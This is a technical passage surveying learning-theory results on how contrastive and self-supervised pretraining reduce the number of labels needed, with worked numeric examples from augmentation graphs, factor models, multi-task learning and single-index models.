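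A small example with four equally common altered images, two of cats and two of dogs, shows why these eigenvectors are useful. Each row of the table gives the probability that each image is the second copy when the first copy is the image on the left. Here the table is also A.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
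| Dog 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dog 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, and (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.8. The other two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), have eigenvalue 0.1. With r = 2, the learner keeps the first two. The two cats then share one set of features, and the two dogs share another.

The weight of the links between classes limits the accuracy. Let t be the list of correct labels, 1 for cat and 0 for dog, over N equally common altered images, and let b be the probability that two copies of a photograph fall in different classes. Write γⱼ for the eigenvalues in decreasing order and tⱼ for the component of t along the jth eigenvector. Then

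Σⱼ (1 − γⱼ)tⱼ² = tᵀ(I − A)t = Nb/2.

The components that the first r eigenvectors miss all have 1 − γⱼ of at least 1 − γᵣ₊₁. Their squares therefore sum to at most Nb/(2(1 − γᵣ₊₁)), and the best linear predictor on the features has a mean squared error of at most

b / (2(1 − γᵣ₊₁)).

In the example, b = 0.1 and γ₃ = 0.1, so the bound is 0.056. The actual error is zero, because t is an exact combination of the first two eigenvectors.

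HaoChen and colleagues state the same result using two other quantities. The first, α, is the lowest possible error rate when guessing the class from an altered copy, and b is at most 2α. The second, ρ, measures how hard the graph is to cut. However we divide the graph into r/2 pieces, at least one piece has a fraction ρ or more of its link weight going to other pieces. The classification error is at most of order α/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. If α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, then α/ρ² is 0.01.

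ρ is well above zero only if r is more than twice the number of clusters in the graph. If dogs and cats form 100 barely connected clusters, one for each breed, the learner needs over 200 features, although the task has only two classes. The theorem still applies when a class contains several clusters, as long as each cluster lies almost entirely within one class.

HaoChen and colleagues write in their introduction that the number of labels only needs to be linear in the number of features, but their final theorem is weaker. With k classes, r features and n labels, its error term for labelled data is of order kr√(r/n), so an error of ε takes about k²r³/ε² labels. For ten classes, 20 features and an error of 0.1, that is 80 million labels, whereas σ²r/n with σ² = 1 gives about 200. The bound is probably very loose, but its term for labelled data doesn't depend on the input dimension or the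 complexity of the network.

### When labels only name the components

Suppose augmentations never cross classes, and each class is a single connected component, meaning that chains of shared copies connect any two of its photographs. Then b = 0, and exactly k eigenvectors have eigenvalue 1. With r = k, photographs in the same class get identical features, and photographs in different classes get features at right angles to each other. The learner has grouped the photographs by class without using labels, so it needs labels only to name the groups.

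One label per group is enough if someone picks the right photographs to label. Random labels will repeat some classes before reaching others. With ten equally likely classes, when j are still unseen, the next label is new with probability j/10, so the next new class takes 10/j labels on average. The total is

10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29.3.

About 29 random labels are enough on average to see each of the ten classes at least once, whether the photographs have 100 dimensions or a million. With 51 labels, the chance of seeing them all is 95%. A learner that already has the list of ten names can fill in the last one by elimination, which reduces the average to about 19.

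The error falls exponentially with the number of labels. After n labels, the expected share of photographs in unnamed groups is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 labels and 0.5% for 50. This is faster than the usual rate of k/n because the labels contain no noise. If some labels were wrong, the learner would need several per group so that it could take a majority vote.

The number of labels needed depends on the number of components, even if there are more components than classes. If each of the ten classes consists of ten unconnected breeds of equal size, getting at least one label from each of the 100 components takes about 519 labels on average. Blum and Mitchell's memorising learner worked the same way, with web pages grouped by shared descriptions.

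A supervised learner could apply the same augmentations to its labelled photographs, but that would reach only their immediate neighbours in the graph. The chains to the rest of the class run through other photographs, which unlabelled data provide and augmentation alone does not. The input dimension can still matter a great deal for finding the components.

### What happens when augmentations cross classes

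*Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) bounds the error when some augmentations cross classes. The core of the proof applies Johnson and Zhang's 2007 theorem about general graphs to the augmentation graph.

The learner has m inputs, and n of them, chosen at random, have labels. It builds a graph on these m inputs and gives each input a score for every class. The scores minimise the average loss on the labelled inputs plus λ times a penalty, which is large when strongly linked inputs have different scores. Removing one label changes the score at that input by at most an amount proportional to 1/(λn). No single label therefore has much influence, and the learner does almost as well on an input whose label it hasn't seen as on one whose label it has. This leads to

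expected error ≤ C/n + R,

where R is proportional to the weight of the links between inputs of different classes. More labels reduce the first term, and better augmentations reduce the second.

If the graph has q components of similar size, C is proportional to q. If their sizes are very unequal, C grows with m divided by the size of the smallest component, and the rate worsens towards √(q/n). For q = 10 and 1,000 labels, ignoring constants, the rate goes from 0.01 to 0.1.

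In the ideal case, components of unequal size need not slow learning down. A component that holds a share p of the inputs has a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ of remaining unnamed after n labelled examples, so it adds about p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error. This is never more than about 0.37/n, because a component that is easy to miss is also small. With q components, the expected error is therefore at most about 0.37q/n. The slower rate comes from the method or its proof, and a simpler rule avoids it.

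The more important gain over supervised learning is in the constant, where q replaces d. Oberman compares 1/n with a supervised rate of 1/√n, but the excess risk of supervised least squares, σ²d/n, also falls as 1/n.

The theorem covers only the m inputs in the graph. A new photograph isn't a point of the graph, so it has no score. Oberman leaves open the extension to new inputs.

HaoChen and colleagues point out that a graph built on a finite sample has hardly any links, because two photographs in a dataset almost never share an altered copy. Each input would then be its own component, so q = m and the term C/n would be at least of order m/n, which gives no guarantee. The theorem is informative only if the sample is dense enough for links to form, or if the links come from a broader measure of similarity.

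Oberman's simulation avoids this by building a well-connected graph directly, with 6,000 points in ten equal classes and an adjustable number of links between classes. The loss the method minimises had a floor that rose in proportion to the weight of those links, as the term R predicts. But the classification error would have reached zero with enough labels at every setting, so R probably overstates the harm done by a few links between classes.

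Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, analyse contrastive learning without using a graph. They call a representation f sufficient if replacing a copy x with f(x) loses no information about its partner, and they prove that minimising SimCLR's loss gives a nearly sufficient representation. The error on a downstream task then depends on how far f is from sufficient and on how much the augmentations disturb the label. However, sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the information is in a form a probe can easily use. For example, an arbitrary code number for each original photograph would be sufficient but almost useless to a learner with few labels.

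### When copies of different photographs never overlap

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) turns this problem into a general objection. Suppose no two photographs share an altered copy. The contrastive loss is then low when copies of each photograph are together and different photographs are apart, but it doesn't depend on which photographs end up near each other. We could take any good representation and shuffle it, giving each photograph the features of another. Some shuffles leave the loss no higher but make the features almost useless for a linear classifier.

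They prove that when two classes are equally common, for any representation there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose error rate is at least 1/2 − O(√(r log N / N)). With N = 1,000,000 photographs and r = 128 features, that is about 46%, ignoring constants. So a guarantee that depends only on the augmentations, the number of features and the value of the loss can't rule out nearly random guessing.

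In the graph, every photograph is now its own component. N eigenvalues equal 1, so 1 − γᵣ₊₁ is zero for any r below N, and the bound b/(2(1 − γᵣ₊₁)) fails. Tosh and colleagues' result also becomes useless, because g equals N for a real pair and their bound for directly learned features multiplies any excess contrastive loss by (1 + N)⁴, about 6 × 10¹⁴ for 5,000 photographs.

A simple example shows that contrastive learning can work anyway. Each input is a list of coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label depends on the first few. An augmentation multiplies all the other coordinates by a random number between 0 and 1. This seems ideal, because it alters only what is irrelevant. But the signs of the altered coordinates reveal the original exactly, so no two inputs share a copy. Saunshi and colleagues obtained these results:

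| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained representations, the linear one had the worst contrastive loss but the best accuracy, so the value of the loss does not explain its accuracy.

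They then tested whether real augmentations overlap, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs an altered copy came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies. Their theory implies that 1 − γᵣ₊₁ is then at most about 0.01. Even if two copies of a photograph fell in different classes only once in 1,000 times, the graph bound would allow a mean squared error of 0.05.

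This test is suggestive but not conclusive, because it used 5,000 photographs, while HaoChen and colleagues' graph contains every photograph that could occur. The 5,000 can be easy to tell apart even if many other possible photographs fall between them. Identifying the original would be harder with far more photographs to choose from.

The comparison between architectures is stronger evidence. Saunshi and colleagues used contrastive learning to train a ResNet, which is built from convolutions, and a Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, all three reached a similar accuracy for a given loss. Without random cropping, their accuracies at a given loss differed. The researchers then added to each photograph a few random-looking pixels that identified it and survived every augmentation. The transformer and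 the mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. The ResNet did not use the pixels and still classified well.

Even with the full set of augmentations, a slightly modified ResNet could be deliberately trained to have a low contrastive loss but poor accuracy. In experiments on news articles, a simple model based on word counts reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, while lowering the loss could make more flexible networks less accurate. The losses and accuracies were all measured on unseen data, so overfitting doesn't explain the differences.

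### Counting only the clusters a network can separate

In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) accept the objection and revise the theory to address it. The graph may have a huge number of clusters, but a network of limited flexibility can't represent most of the ways to separate them. HaoChen and Ma therefore count only *minimal implementable clusters*, groups that the network can tell apart but can't split further without separating many positive pairs.

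Let β measure how strongly each group holds together, as far as the network can tell. To compute it, take any function the network can represent, and divide its average squared difference between partners by its average squared difference between random members of the group. β is the smallest such ratio. If b is now the probability that partners fall in different groups, and P_min and P_max are the shares of the smallest and largest groups, some linear predictor has a mean squared error of at most

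(b/β) · P_max/(P_min − b).

With ten equal groups, b = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.01. A group can consist of thousands of unconnected photographs without affecting the bound, as long as the network can't separate them. The theorem requires r to equal the number of groups, because a network of limited flexibility might encode the wrong information in any extra features.

The example with +1 and −1 shows how large the difference can be. In HaoChen and Ma's version, the input has d coordinates, augmentations rescale all but the first s, and the label is the sign of one of those first s. A linear feature has the same value on both inputs of every positive pair only if it puts no weight on the rescaled coordinates. It must then be a combination of the first s coordinates, so r = s features are enough for a perfect linear classifier. With no restriction on the network, some minimiser of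 the loss is useless unless r is more than 2^(d−1). For d = 50 and s = 10, 10 linear features are enough, while an unrestricted network needs more than 5 × 10¹⁴ features to rule out a useless minimiser.

Counting implementable clusters would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features here, one for each combination of signs. HaoChen and Ma reduce this to 10 with a second theorem, which counts independent functions that barely change between partners. They also bound the error when both the representation and the probe are learned from finite data. The term for the labelled data shrinks as 1/√n and doesn't depend on the complexity of the network, although it usually grows with the number of features.

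The evidence for real networks is more limited. HaoChen and Ma tested how many clusters a ResNet can implement on CIFAR-10 and found only a small number. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) also supports the general point. It shows that when the data violate a diversity condition, contrastive training fails to recover the underlying geometry, however much data there is, unless the architecture or some other constraint restricts the possible solutions.

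With this repair, part of the saving in labels comes from the network's built-in assumptions, and a supervised learner can use the same network. In the example with 50 coordinates, the supervised learner could also apply the augmentation to a single labelled input, see which 40 coordinates it rescales, and drop them. That would leave the same ten features without any unlabelled data.

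## How much unlabelled data it takes

Premise 4 is that there is enough unlabelled data to find the representation accurately. A variant of Lee and colleagues' Gaussian example shows roughly how much is needed.

Suppose the label Y is a single number with variance 1, and the input X₁ = aY + noise is a list of d numbers, where a has length 1 and the noise is independent with variance 1 in each coordinate. Let X₂ be a single number, Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The average of X₂ given X₁ is the same as the average of Y given X₁, so the pretext task is the downstream task with noisier labels. Given X₁, the variance of Y is 0.5 and the variance of X₂ is 1.5. Least squares on the raw input therefore has an excess risk of about 0.5d/n with n labels and 1.5d/m with m unlabelled pairs.

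Each unlabelled pair is worth a third of a labelled example here. With d = 1,000, supervised least squares needs about 50,000 labels to reach an excess risk of 0.01. A learner with 300,000 unlabelled pairs needs about 100 labels, because its probe has a single weight to fit. The input dimension matters as much as before, but it now determines the number of unlabelled pairs, m, instead of the number of labels, n.

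### A bound with separate terms for the two kinds of data

*On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for a broad class of models. It assumes that an unobserved variable z connects the input x to the label y, so that x and y are independent given z. For example, z could be the cluster that x belongs to. The learner has a set Φ of candidate models for how x relates to z, and a set Ψ of candidates for how y depends on z.

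It first picks the candidate in Φ that makes the m unlabelled inputs most likely. Then it keeps that choice fixed and picks the candidate in Ψ whose predictions have the smallest loss on the n labelled examples. If the loss is bounded, the excess risk is at most of order

κ√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n),

up to logarithmic factors. C_Φ and C_Ψ are roughly the logarithms of the number of meaningfully different candidates in each set, which are often close to the number of parameters. For comparison, the standard bound for a supervised learner that has to choose from both sets using only the labels is √(C_ΦΨ/n), where C_ΦΨ measures the set of all combined predictors.

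The factor κ comes from a condition that Ge and colleagues call *informative*. A model class is informative if any candidate that nearly matches the distribution of the inputs also nearly matches the relation between the inputs and z. More exactly, for every candidate φ,

(distance between φ and the truth on (x, z)) ≤ κ · (distance between φ and the truth on x),

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The condition allows the learner to transform z first, as long as the downstream step can undo the transformation. Otherwise it would fail even for simple clusters, because unlabelled data can't determine which cluster is number 1 and which is number 2.

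Most of the proof follows from this. Maximum likelihood matches the distribution of x to within about √(C_Φ/m), and under the informative condition, the error in the joint distribution of x and z is at most κ times as large. The second term is the usual error in choosing a predictor from Ψ with n labels.

Ge and colleagues also give a simple counterexample in which κ would have to be infinite. Let x be standard Gaussian and z = Ax, where A is an unknown matrix. The distribution of x is the same for every A, so even an infinite amount of unlabelled data contains no information about A. If A has only one row and y = z + noise, this is the unrestricted linear problem of Mourtada's theorem, in which knowing the input distribution exactly doesn't help. (There are also worst-case results for other kinds of problem, which a later section covers.)

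They describe their condition as necessary, but the counterexample shows only that some condition is needed. Theirs is stricter than it needs to be, because it requires the learner to recover all of z, including any parts the label doesn't depend on.

The framework also covers a version of contrastive learning. Two independent inputs x and x′ count as similar with probability 1/(1 + exp(−f(x)ᵀf(x′))), where f is an unknown representation with r features and length at most 1. The labelled term is then of order √(1/n), regardless of r. But κ is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ]. The squared features sum to at most 1, so λ is at most 1/r and κ grows at least as fast as √r. A representation with more features therefore needs more unlabelled data.

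### What a comparison of upper bounds can prove

Ge and colleagues conclude that pretraining has a rigorous advantage when m is much larger than n and C_ΦΨ is much larger than C_Ψ. This doesn't quite follow, because they compare two upper bounds, and a supervised learner's actual risk may be far below its bound.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem. In a *factor model*, the input is x = Bz + noise, where z is a list of r independent standard Gaussian factors, B is an unknown d × r matrix, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. The label is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise. With d = 1,000 and r = 10, B has 10,000 entries. If all constants are 1, the pretraining bound is √(10,000/m) + √(10/n), which reaches 0.02 with m = 100 million unlabelled inputs and n = 100,000 labels. The supervised bound, √(10,000/n), needs 25 million labels to reach 0.02, so pretraining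 seems to reduce the number of labels 250-fold.

But the best predictor here is a linear function of x. Ordinary least squares has an excess risk of about d/n when σ² = 1, which is 0.02 with no unlabelled data and 50,000 labels, half the number in the pretraining bound. Ge and colleagues note that their general rate can be improved for this model, and they prove a sharper bound of order d/m + r/n.

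The paper's second example has a similar problem. The inputs form K equally common Gaussian clusters, and each cluster has a usual label of 0 or 1. The pretraining bound is √(dK/m) + √(K/n), compared with √(dK/n) for supervised learning. With d = 1,000 and K = 10, the supervised bound is above 1 and therefore useless with fewer than 10,000 labels.

However, the theorem assumes that the cluster centres are at least 100√(d log K) apart, which is about 4,800 in this case, while two points in the same cluster are typically √(2d) ≈ 45 apart. A supervised learner can use these distances to tell which of its labelled points belong together, then take a majority vote within each group. Unless the labels are very noisy, about a hundred labels are enough. So the number of labels doesn't grow with d even without pretraining, and the apparent advantage of pretraining comes entirely from a loose bound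 for supervised learning.

### The exact risk in the limit of large samples

To show that pretraining helps, we need to know the risk itself, not just a bound on it. Tinati and Tu's *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) calculates the risk for squared error and a linear probe, in the limit where m and n both grow and their ratio approaches a constant. It assumes that f\* is exactly linear in the ideal representation, so error comes only from finite data.

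One difficulty is that the learned features don't converge to a single solution. A contrastive loss, for example, depends only on inner products between features, so rotating all the features leaves it unchanged, and two training runs can end up with differently rotated versions. Tinati and Tu get around this by tracking quantities that rotation doesn't affect. A least-squares probe makes the same predictions from rotated features as from the originals, so rotation doesn't change its risk.

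The excess risk then has three parts. Fitting r features to noisy labels adds about σ²r/n, as in the first section. The second part comes from errors in the representation. With m unlabelled examples, the learned features differ from the ideal ones by an amount of order 1/√m, so f\* is no longer exactly a linear function of them. The part of f\* that they miss is also of order 1/√m, and squaring it gives an error of order 1/m. The third part arises because the probe tries to fit the missing part of f\* on a finite sample, and it becomes negligible in the limit. Multiplying by n gives

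n · (excess risk) → σ²r + (n/m) · Q,

where Q is a random quantity that depends on the pretraining loss, the data and the task.

Halving the pretraining term here takes twice as much unlabelled data, compared with four times as much under the general bound of Ge and colleagues.

Tinati and Tu's supervised baseline has the same set of possible features but no unlabelled data. It fits the features and the probe together by minimising squared error on the labelled examples. Its scaled excess risk approaches σ²d_base, where d_base is the number of independent ways small changes to the features and the probe can change the predictor. This number can be far below the parameter count. For example, if the features are r linear functions of d inputs, there are dr + r weights, but the predictor is one linear function of x, so d_base = d.

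Pretraining therefore has the lower average risk when

m/n > E[Q] / (σ²(d_base − r)).

(Strictly, Tinati and Tu prove that the distribution of the risk converges. For the averages to converge too, they need an additional condition that they don't prove.)

A simulation also tested the prediction with a nonlinear representation. The inputs came from four Gaussian clusters in 20 dimensions, with twice as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones. As n grew, the distribution of the scaled excess risk approached the predicted one. In a related calculation, Q grew slowly with the input dimension and fell rapidly as the clusters moved further apart.

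### The factor model in numbers

The factor model gives a simple formula. Maximum likelihood on the unlabelled inputs amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most. The label is a single number, so k = 1, but the representation has to keep all r factors because the unlabelled data don't reveal which of them the label depends on. On average, the scaled excess risk is

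σ²r + (n/m) · v · (d − r),

where v is a constant that depends on the strength of the factors and how the label uses them. With d = 1,000, r = 10 and v = σ² = 1, it takes these values:

| Unlabelled inputs | From fitting the probe | From errors in the representation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = n | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| m = 10n | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| m = 100n | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 10 |

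Supervised least squares has a scaled excess risk of σ²d = 1,000, so the two methods break even at m = n. In general, pretraining wins when

σ²r + (n/m)v(d − r) < σ²d, which simplifies to m/n > v/σ².

The break-even ratio doesn't depend on d, because learning the d − r irrelevant directions from labels and ruling them out with unlabelled data both become more expensive in the same proportion. But getting most of the benefit does depend on d. For the total to be within a factor of two of its floor σ²r, the second term must be at most σ²r, which requires

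m/n ≥ (v/σ²) · (d − r)/r.

That is 99 in this example. If d were a million, the methods would still perform equally well at m = n, but getting within a factor of two of the floor would take about 100,000 unlabelled inputs per label.

Least squares needs about 100,000 labels to reach an excess risk of 0.01. The pretrained learner needs about 1,100 labels if it has a million unlabelled inputs, about 2,000 if it has 200,000, and 10,000 if it has 110,000. With fewer than 99,000 unlabelled inputs, it can't reach 0.01 unless it also adjusts the representation. Without that adjustment, reaching an excess risk of ε requires the number of unlabelled inputs, m, to exceed v(d − r)/ε, which is about the number of labels least squares needs. So in this example, premise 4 requires roughly one unlabelled input for every label saved, and preferably somewhat more.

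### Weak factors and noisy labels

The constant v can make this exchange rate much better or worse. Let sᵢ be the strength of factor i, meaning the variance it adds to the input in its own direction, where the noise has variance 1. Let θᵢ be the label's weight on that factor. Then

v = Σᵢ θᵢ² / (sᵢ(1 + sᵢ)).

(The formula for v in Tinati and Tu's paper is missing a factor of 1/sᵢ² in each term, because the derivation leaves out one effect of errors in the learned features. The two versions agree when every strength is 1, as in the table.)

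Weak factors take more unlabelled data to learn because they are hard to distinguish from noise in the inputs. If all factors have the same strength s and the label has no noise, then σ² = Σᵢ θᵢ²/(1 + s), and the break-even ratio v/σ² is 1/s. At s = 0.1, pretraining needs ten unlabelled inputs per label to match least squares. Adding noise to the labels lowers the ratio, because it makes each label less informative without changing the unlabelled inputs.

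A weak factor that the label doesn't depend on has θᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to v. But the constant κ of Ge and colleagues grows as the cube of 1/√sᵢ, where i is the weakest factor, whether or not the label depends on that factor.

### Is least squares the right baseline?

Tinati and Tu's baseline is fairer than most because it has access to the same features, but it doesn't use the distribution of its own labelled inputs. A supervised learner could run principal component analysis on those n inputs and then fit a probe. To leading order, this has the same risk as pretraining with m = n.

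With strong factors, most of the gain requires no additional inputs. If s = 10 and σ² = 1, then v = 0.1, and the scaled excess risk falls from 1,000 to 10 + 99 = 109 without them. Unlimited unlabelled data would then reduce it to 10, which is an 11-fold reduction from 109, compared with a 100-fold reduction from 1,000.

At s = 1, principal component analysis on the labelled inputs does no better than least squares, but the two methods' errors outside the ten factor directions are uncorrelated. Averaging the two predictors therefore halves that part of the risk and gives a total risk of about 505. Pretraining matches this averaged predictor at m = 2n, whereas it matches least squares at m = n. With a large m, pretraining still does better than the averaged predictor, but by a smaller margin than over least squares.

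### When the samples are not large

All these numbers are limits with d fixed, so they are reliable only when n and m are large compared with d. (The probe has only r weights, so n probably only needs to be large compared with r there, but the least-squares baseline needs n to be large compared with d.) The formula can be very wrong when m is not much larger than d. A classical result on principal component analysis in high dimensions is that the leading directions in the data are almost unrelated to the true factors if m is below about d/s². With d = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the first 100,000 unlabelled inputs are therefore nearly useless to this method.

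The sharper bound of Ge and colleagues holds for finite samples if m is large compared with d and n is large compared with r, but its constants are very loose. For the example in the table, they multiply d/m by 3,645 and r/n by 9, not counting further unspecified constants, whereas the exact multipliers in the limit are about 1. Planning a dataset with this bound would mean collecting thousands of times more unlabelled data than necessary.

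### Learning the representation from other labelled tasks

Unlabelled inputs are not the only possible source of a representation. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse a learner that has T other tasks with n₁ labelled examples each. In their simplest model, every task's label is a different weighted sum of the same r linear features of x, plus noise. The learner finds the features that fit all T tasks best and then trains a probe on n examples of the task of interest. If the inputs have the same distribution in every task, the excess risk is at most of order

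σ²(dr/(n₁T) + r/n),

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the same as for self-supervised learning. In the first, n₁T is the total number of labelled examples from the other tasks, so pooling them works.

The other tasks have to be diverse for this to hold. If they are only assumed to be random draws from some population, as in earlier analyses, the error can remain of order 1/T however many examples each task has. Du and colleagues assume instead that the tasks' weights cover all r directions about equally, and that T is at least 2r. Each direction then gets the equivalent of about T/r tasks, or n₁T/r examples, and the error in learning a direction in d dimensions from that many examples is about σ²dr/(n₁T).

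They also need n₁ to be large compared with d, so each of the other tasks must have enough labels for least squares to solve it on its own. With d = 1,000 and r = 10, the minimum of 20 tasks with 10,000 labels each gives a first term of about 0.05, ignoring constants. With 1,000 labels for the task of interest, the second term is 0.01. Least squares would need about 17,000 labels for that task to reach the same total of 0.06, but the saving relies on 200,000 labels that someone has already collected for other purposes.

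In the factor model with v = 1, the same number of unlabelled inputs would give a representation error of about 0.005, ten times smaller. Each input contains information about all ten factors, while a label from another task contains information about only one combination of them. But the multi-task approach also works when the inputs are standard Gaussian, as in the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, where unlabelled data are useless.

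Filling in a missing patch resembles multi-task learning, because predicting each hidden pixel is a separate task whose labels come from the image itself. The diversity condition then corresponds to Lee and colleagues' requirement that the class means be linearly independent. But Du and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly, because these tasks all share the same inputs and their noise may be correlated.

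### Can more pretraining data change the rate?

In the bounds so far, more pretraining data reduces a separate term but leaves the term for labelled data at σ²r/n or √(C_Ψ/n), however large m is. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that such bounds don't capture the observation that, in practice, larger pretrained models need fewer examples to learn a new task.

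They consider a pretrained model with two parts, a feature extractor that processes the input and a head that produces the output. The learner keeps both parts fixed and trains a smaller function, an *adapter*, that goes between them. They call the target function *caulkable* if some adapter makes the whole model match it closely. (Caulking is filling a gap between two surfaces.)

The number of labels needed depends on how complicated the adapter has to be. Suppose an adapter with J parameters can come within J^(−a) of the ideal one, and the head doesn't magnify small differences too much. The same calculation as for smooth functions, with a in place of s/d, then gives an excess risk of about n^(−2a/(2a+1)).

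If a better pretrained model leaves a simpler function to learn, a rises and the exponent of n improves. For the earlier function of 20 variables with two derivatives, a is 0.1 without pretraining. If pretraining leaves only a function of two variables with two derivatives to learn, a rises to 1, and the estimated number of labels needed for an excess risk of 0.01 falls from 10¹² to 1,000. Such a gain is much larger than the gain from reducing r, but a supervised network that can exploit composition may achieve it too.

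Fukuchi and colleagues assume that pretraining achieves caulkability. They give no algorithm for doing so, and they list finding one as an open question. Their theorem therefore doesn't determine how large m has to be for a given a, or whether unlabelled data are enough.

Their experiments are suggestive but small. They pretrained two image networks, with 26 million and 68 million parameters, on several styles of image and then adapted them to clip art. The larger network did best with a single-layer adapter, while the smaller one needed a deeper adapter. They found a similar pattern when they connected image encoders with 86 million and 303 million parameters to a small language model. But these comparisons varied the size of the pretrained model and the depth of the adapter, not the number of labels, so they didn't measure the exponent in the theorem.

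## Label savings that come from easier training

In the results so far, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels by leaving the probe with fewer features to fit. They can also reduce it by making training easier. An efficient algorithm may need far more labels than the problem strictly requires, because it can't search through every possible answer. Unlabelled data can make the search easier, so that the algorithm needs fewer labels, even if a learner with unlimited computing power would need as many as before.

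### Labels that any learner needs and labels that a fast learner needs

The *statistical* requirement of a problem is the number of labels needed when computing time is unlimited. The *computational* requirement is the number needed when the algorithm's running time can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, constructed a problem in which a fast learner needs far more examples than a learner with unlimited time. The learner has to learn a string of digits that encodes a solution to a logical formula with N yes-or-no variables. Each informative example contains the formula and one digit of the string. With unlimited time, one such example is enough, because the learner can try all 2^N combinations of the variables. A fast learner can read most of the digits directly, which takes on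 the order of N examples. If solving such formulas takes exponential time, as is widely believed, every fast learner needs at least some fixed fraction of N examples.

Single-index models have a similar gap. About d labels carry enough information to learn the model, but online gradient descent needs about d^(ℓ−1) labels when the information exponent ℓ is at least 3.

### A better starting point

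*Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) studies a single-index model y = φ(wᵀx) + noise in which the inputs contain some information about w. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 + λ along one direction u and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to u. The overlap η = uᵀw measures how closely u aligns with w. Both λ and η stay fixed as the input dimension d grows, and the learner knows φ.

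Pretraining estimates u by running principal component analysis on the unlabelled inputs. The learner then runs online gradient descent on the labelled examples, starting from this estimate and keeping the weight vector at length 1. Jones-McCormick and colleagues compare this with the same gradient descent started from a random direction.

Suppose φ has an information exponent of at least 3, and the average of φ² rises when its argument varies more. For suitably small steps, they prove the following:

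- From a random start, the overlap with w goes to zero if n is small compared with d².
- From the pretrained start, the algorithm finds w if n grows even slightly faster than d, for example as d log d. This requires η to be large enough, and the expected loss must lead gradient descent to w from a whole region around it. The number of unlabelled inputs must also grow slightly faster than d.

All Hermite polynomials of degree 3 or more meet these conditions when η is large enough. In a simulation with φ(z) = z³ − 3z, d = 1,000, λ = 1 and η = 0.45, training from the pretrained start led to w. Training from the random start made little or no progress in 1.5 million steps, each using a new label.

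The pretrained start, u, is better because the error falls all the way along the arc from u to w, whereas a typical random direction is close to a point where training can get stuck. The pretrained start does this despite making less accurate predictions at first. Ignoring label noise, the mean squared error in this example is 64.8 at u and 16.9 at a typical random direction.

### Why a random start can fail with any amount of data

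The trap is easiest to see when η = 1, so that the stretched direction is the target direction. Let t be the overlap between the learner's current direction and w. For φ(z) = z³ − 3z and λ = 0.5, the expected loss without label noise is

29.625 + 9t² − 47.25t³ + 6.75t⁴ + 1.875t⁶.

The term 9t² arises because predictions grow as the learner's direction approaches the stretched one, and large predictions increase the loss while they are almost unrelated to the labels. The term −47.25t³ comes from the growing agreement between predictions and labels, but for small t it is much smaller in magnitude than 9t². The loss therefore rises until t is about 0.13, then falls to zero at t = 1.

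With d = 1,000, a random direction has an overlap of about 0.03, so gradient descent pushes the overlap back towards zero. In the simulations of Jones-McCormick and colleagues, a start at t = 0.1 also lost its overlap, while a start at t = 0.25 reached the target. They prove that, for large d, a random start fails with any number of labels, as long as the step size stays below a limit that falls as the number of labels grows.

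*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) represents pretraining in the same way, but for a strong model that learns from a weaker one. Principal component analysis also places this model's starting point inside the region from which gradient descent can succeed.

Without a stretched direction, unlabelled data contain no information about w, but a related labelled task could still provide a good start. If the starting overlap is d^(−ζ), online gradient descent needs about d^(1+2ζ(ℓ−2)) labels for ℓ ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. With ℓ = 3 and d = 1,000, it needs about a million labels for a random start (ζ = 1/2), 32,000 for an overlap of 0.18 (ζ = 1/4), and 1,000 for an overlap that doesn't shrink with d (ζ = 0).

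### The number of labels still grows with d

Here, pretraining reduces the number of labels from at least order d² to just over order d, whereas the earlier reduction was from d to k. A task with twice as many input dimensions therefore still needs about twice as many labels after pretraining.

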